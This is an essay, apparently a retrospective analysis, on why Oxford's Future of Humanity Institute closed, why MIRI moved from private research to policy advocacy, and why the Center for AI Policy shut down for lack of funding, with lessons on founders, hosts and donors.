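The philosophy faculty had to approve FHI's hiring and process its grants. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that could improve the world. FHI eventually became larger than the faculty and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers.

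The faculty's procedures were slow. FHI's staff once had to read and write 308 emails to get a small grant into the institute's account after the funder and the university had approved it. During the pandemic, FHI researcher Jan Kulveit wanted to expand a project that forecast the spread of Covid-19. A donor offered the money, but accepting it through the university proved too difficult, so the project was not expanded.

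FHI also caused some of its own trouble. Staff travelled without completing risk assessments, and the faculty ended up paying for a guest's SIM card that FHI had forgotten to cancel. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former FHI administrator, wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Sandberg largely accepts this criticism. He writes that FHI invested too little in university politics, made serious mistakes in communicating with the rest of Oxford and, as it grew, didn't replace its informal structure well.

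In 2020 the faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising. The freeze was especially damaging because FHI's contracts were short. If an institute has 40 people on two-year contracts, extends 30% of the contracts and can't hire, it will have 12 people left after two years without dismissing anyone. FHI shrank more slowly than this, partly because the university allowed occasional exceptions. By June 2022 it was back to its 2017 size.

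More money couldn't solve this problem, and much of the £13.3 million remained unspent. In resource dependence terms, FHI's essential resource was permission to hire, which only Oxford could give. Open Philanthropy asked the university's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy, but FHI staff told Ough that the request was badly received. They considered leaving Oxford or moving to the physics faculty, but they valued the connection with the university, and the move to physics never happened. GovAI left in 2021 to escape the restrictions imposed by FHI's faculty, and it is still operating.

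Some of FHI's own staff were also unhappy with Bostrom. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. In his resignation letter, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, though Cotton-Barratt hadn't sent it there. Bostrom thought it set FHI back by about a year.

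In January 2023 Bostrom learned that a critic was about to publish a 1996 email in which Bostrom had used a racial slur and claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people. He published it himself with an apology. Oxford suspended him while it investigated, and in August it told him that his apology was sincere and that it didn't think he held racist views. The freeze had begun more than two years earlier, so the email didn't start FHI's decline. But during the suspension Oxford wouldn't discuss FHI's future with anyone else there, because that was Bostrom's job as director, so FHI had nobody to negotiate for it for about seven months.

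Late that year the faculty announced that it wouldn't renew the remaining contracts. FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

### What has Oxford said?

Oxford has said very little about why it closed FHI. It said in a statement that it regularly considers the best structures for research, decided to close FHI after doing so, and recognises the institute's "important contribution". When Ough sent detailed questions, the university replied with the same statement. The faculty's chair, Chris Timpson, declined to comment.

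Bostrom says the university told him that it lacked the capacity to manage FHI, and that the email had nothing to do with the decision. Oxford has neither contradicted him nor publicly explained the freeze.

Almost everything known about the dispute comes from FHI's side. Ough's account is more detached than Sandberg's, but he relied heavily on former staff, and the magazine that published him, Asterisk, receives money from Open Philanthropy, FHI's largest funder. Still, several of those former staff blame FHI as well as Oxford, and their criticism of their own side is more credible. Ough also notes that the Global Priorities Institute, which studied similar questions in the same faculty in a more conventional academic style, was still there when FHI closed. This suggests the faculty could work with an institute studying these questions, though perhaps only one that behaved more like a philosophy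 department.

### MIRI's private research

MIRI has its own board and didn't depend on a university. For years it published mathematical work on how a highly capable AI might reason and make decisions. In 2017 it also began a research programme that it hoped would lead to AI systems people could understand and control more easily.

In November 2018 Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, announced that the institute would keep most new results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. He worried that some results might help others build dangerous AI sooner. He also thought researchers would make faster progress if they didn't have to keep explaining and defending unfinished ideas.

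Outside reviews of MIRI's earlier work had affected its funding. In 2016 Open Philanthropy asked academics to review several of MIRI's papers, and they were mostly unimpressed. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a fairly modest $500,000. MIRI then published a paper on logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical claims. A machine learning researcher reviewed it very favourably, which helped persuade Open Philanthropy to give MIRI $3.75 million in 2017.

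Once MIRI's main research was private, outsiders could no longer judge it in this way. In April 2020 Open Philanthropy gave the institute $7.7 million, its largest grant to MIRI. That December Malo Bourgon, then a senior manager, wrote that the programme MIRI began in 2017 had largely failed. Neither Soares nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, was hopeful enough about it to keep it as the institute's main work.

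MIRI deserves credit for admitting failure so plainly, which few research organisations do. But the people who chose the programme also judged it. An outside expert might have found a flaw in 2018, or seen promise in part of the work that MIRI abandoned. MIRI hasn't published a detailed account of what it tried, so other researchers can't easily learn from the failure and may repeat it.

MIRI's secrecy could still have been the right choice if its results would have helped people build dangerous AI. Outsiders can't judge this without seeing the results. MIRI could have partly addressed this by showing the work to a few independent experts under confidentiality agreements and publishing their overall judgement. Evaluators accept similar limits on what they can disclose when they test unreleased AI models.

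### Did MIRI drift or adapt?

MIRI had time to look for a new approach because it had large reserves. In 2021 an anonymous donor gave it cryptocurrency worth about $15.6 million, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, gave about $4.4 million more. MIRI held no public fundraiser between 2019 and late 2025.

In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) called in TIME for a worldwide halt to the training of the most powerful AI models. Malo Bourgon became MIRI's chief executive that October, with Nate Soares as president and Yudkowsky as chair of the board. In January 2024 MIRI published a strategy that put policy and public communication ahead of research and aimed for an international agreement to stop progress towards AI smarter than people. The team working on MIRI's older mathematical questions left that year to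 continue independently. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller.

MIRI's change of course was mostly adaptation, by the test for telling drift from a justified change. MIRI still wanted to prevent AI from destroying humanity, but it had concluded that its own research wouldn't succeed in time. It also sacrificed the work that had made its reputation. Money doesn't seem to have been the reason, because MIRI could have paid for several more years of research.

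MIRI's change of course relied on a questionable inference, though. The failure of one MIRI programme is weak evidence that everyone else's technical research will fail too, and many researchers at universities and AI companies think their own methods are making progress. MIRI has other arguments for its pessimism, but it can't use its private results to persuade people who haven't seen them.

It is also hard to say what would show that the new strategy was a mistake. MIRI has long thought humanity's chances were poor, so if no treaty is signed, it could say that even a good plan would probably have failed. Smaller results would be more informative, such as whether officials who have read its proposals support any part of them.

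### Two years in Washington

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) tried to persuade the US Congress to pass strong AI safety laws. *Introducing the Center for AI Policy and we're hiring* names Thomas Larsen as its first chief executive and says its early money came from Lightspeed Grants and private donors. The first team were volunteers with no political experience. Much of that team soon left, and Jason Green-Lowe, a lawyer who had joined as legislative director, took over.

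CAIP's main proposal was a model bill that would make developers hire independent auditors for their most advanced models. A small government office would check the audits and could block a model's release. CAIP held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff, organised eight briefings and persuaded three offices to change draft bills, but none of those three bills passed.

The most detailed public account of why CAIP closed is *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down* by Tristan Williams, who worked on its policy team. Williams (2025) writes that "we don't really know" whether the work had any impact. CAIP was building relationships that it hoped to use after an AI accident or some other event made Congress want to act. An organisation with that strategy may have almost nothing to show for years and then have a large effect within a few weeks, but CAIP closed before such an event happened.

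The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) reached its full staff of ten in January 2025, when it needed about $133,000 a month. By early May it had about $150,000, enough for roughly five weeks. It stopped most of its work in June and laid off most of its staff, according to a notice from the organisation. It kept a small reserve to review important federal bills and support a network of volunteers. To restart, it would need about $150,000 a month for at least six months, or $900,000.

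### Why did CAIP's donors stop?

CAIP raised money easily in 2024, when several donors gave six-figure sums, sometimes after a single half-hour call. Its leaders thought their main problem was finding staff, so they hired as fast as they could. The next year they unsuccessfully asked at least eight funders and individual donors for support, including Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy and MIRI.

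Williams gives both internal and external reasons. Several people told him that CAIP's biggest mistake was hiring too quickly, which left some people in unsuitable jobs and the organisation short of technical knowledge. Staff also disagreed about how to pursue the mission, which contributed to two founding team members leaving early. One person who left had become less hopeful that Congress would soon pass significant legislation and wasn't excited about the team.

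Williams also thinks funders set too high a standard for advocacy. They worried that it could entrench bad laws or make AI safety partisan, and he thinks they expected outstanding leaders and very experienced staff. Grants also favoured research, which may have added to the problem. Gifts to CAIP weren't tax-deductible either, because it existed mainly to lobby.

None of the funders that refused seems to have explained its decision publicly. In November 2024, Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's work on AI governance, had written in *lukeprog's Quick takes* that most of its grants in the area went to training people and basic research instead of advocacy for specific measures because so much about AI risk was uncertain. Open Philanthropy also warned that a refusal does not reveal the reason for it. Now called Coefficient Giving, it says that some excellent opportunities, such as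 certain conservative policy groups, fall outside the scope of Good Ventures, its main source of money.

Outsiders disagreed about whether to rescue CAIP. One donor thought it was the best available use of his money and gave $10,000. A sceptic replied to CAIP's public appeal that when every other large funder has rejected an organisation, there is usually a reason, and funders have strong incentives not to publish it.

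CAIP's own mistakes probably explain its closure better than a general dislike of advocacy among funders. Other advocacy groups found money in the same period, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported CAIP more than once. Williams began his account believing that funders broadly opposed advocacy, but changed his mind after talking to people who knew how funders made decisions. His change of mind is better evidence than a rejected applicant's complaint, because he had reasons to blame the funders. However, funders' high standards still matter to a group with ordinary weaknesses, and a research group with similar staffing problems might have survived.

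CAIP's rapid growth also left it little time to recover. If it had stayed at half its final size from January 2025, with half the costs, it would have saved about $270,000 by May and, with its reserve, could have run for about six more months. That might have been long enough to learn whether it would receive a grant that autumn. CAIP's leaders replied that a smaller team would have lost credibility with Congress, which expected it to have experts, lobbyists and links to voters.

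### Founders, hosts and donors

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had plenty of unspent money but was the easiest of the three organisations to close, because it was part of Oxford and couldn't hire or sign contracts without the university. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was independent, so when its main research failed, it could spend several years thinking before it tried something else. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) was also legally independent, but it had only five weeks of money left and no time to rethink its strategy.

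FHI and MIRI also depended heavily on their founders. Bostrom attracted talented people to FHI, but he was its only recognised link to Oxford's leaders, so FHI could not negotiate with them after he was suspended. A deputy with authority to deal with the university would have helped. At MIRI, a research programme ended because two people lost hope. CAIP had the opposite problem, since its first leaders left before it had settled on a direction.

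Better management would probably have helped FHI and CAIP, as their own staff say, but its importance is easy to exaggerate in hindsight. People look for mistakes when an organisation closes, and any organisation has some. Many successful research groups have a director who delegates badly. Bostrom's weaknesses as a manager became dangerous once FHI had 40 staff and a host that was losing patience, as did CAIP's hiring mistakes when its donors grew more selective.

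### What lasted?

Researchers and officials still use FHI's concept of existential risk, and its former staff work at AI companies, research institutes and government agencies. But the closure still did harm. FHI's troubles kept it from finishing its Covid project, for example, and its former staff may achieve less apart than they did together. Sandberg thinks FHI could have done far more, though he is glad it didn't survive merely to keep itself going.

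Work can be widely influential without having a good impact. Elon Musk and Sam Altman both praised *Superintelligence* before they helped found OpenAI. The book may have reduced the danger from AI by making them more careful, increased it by helping convince them to build powerful AI themselves, or done both.

MIRI has influenced the debate more clearly than it has solved the technical problem. By 2026 the heads of frontier developers were calling for a slower pace, though not for the halt that MIRI wants. Security incidents at their own companies explain these calls at least as well as MIRI's campaign does.

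CAIP left much less behind, partly because it lasted only two years. Larsen later helped write *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI. Williams's account of the closure influenced at least one guide for donors, *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*. Illinois has since required audits of large frontier developers, much as CAIP wanted Congress to do, but there is no evidence that CAIP contributed to this.

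Before CAIP closed, Williams collected its internal documents for anyone who wants to start a similar group. MIRI could likewise help researchers by describing what it tried between 2017 and 2020, if it no longer thinks the results are dangerous.
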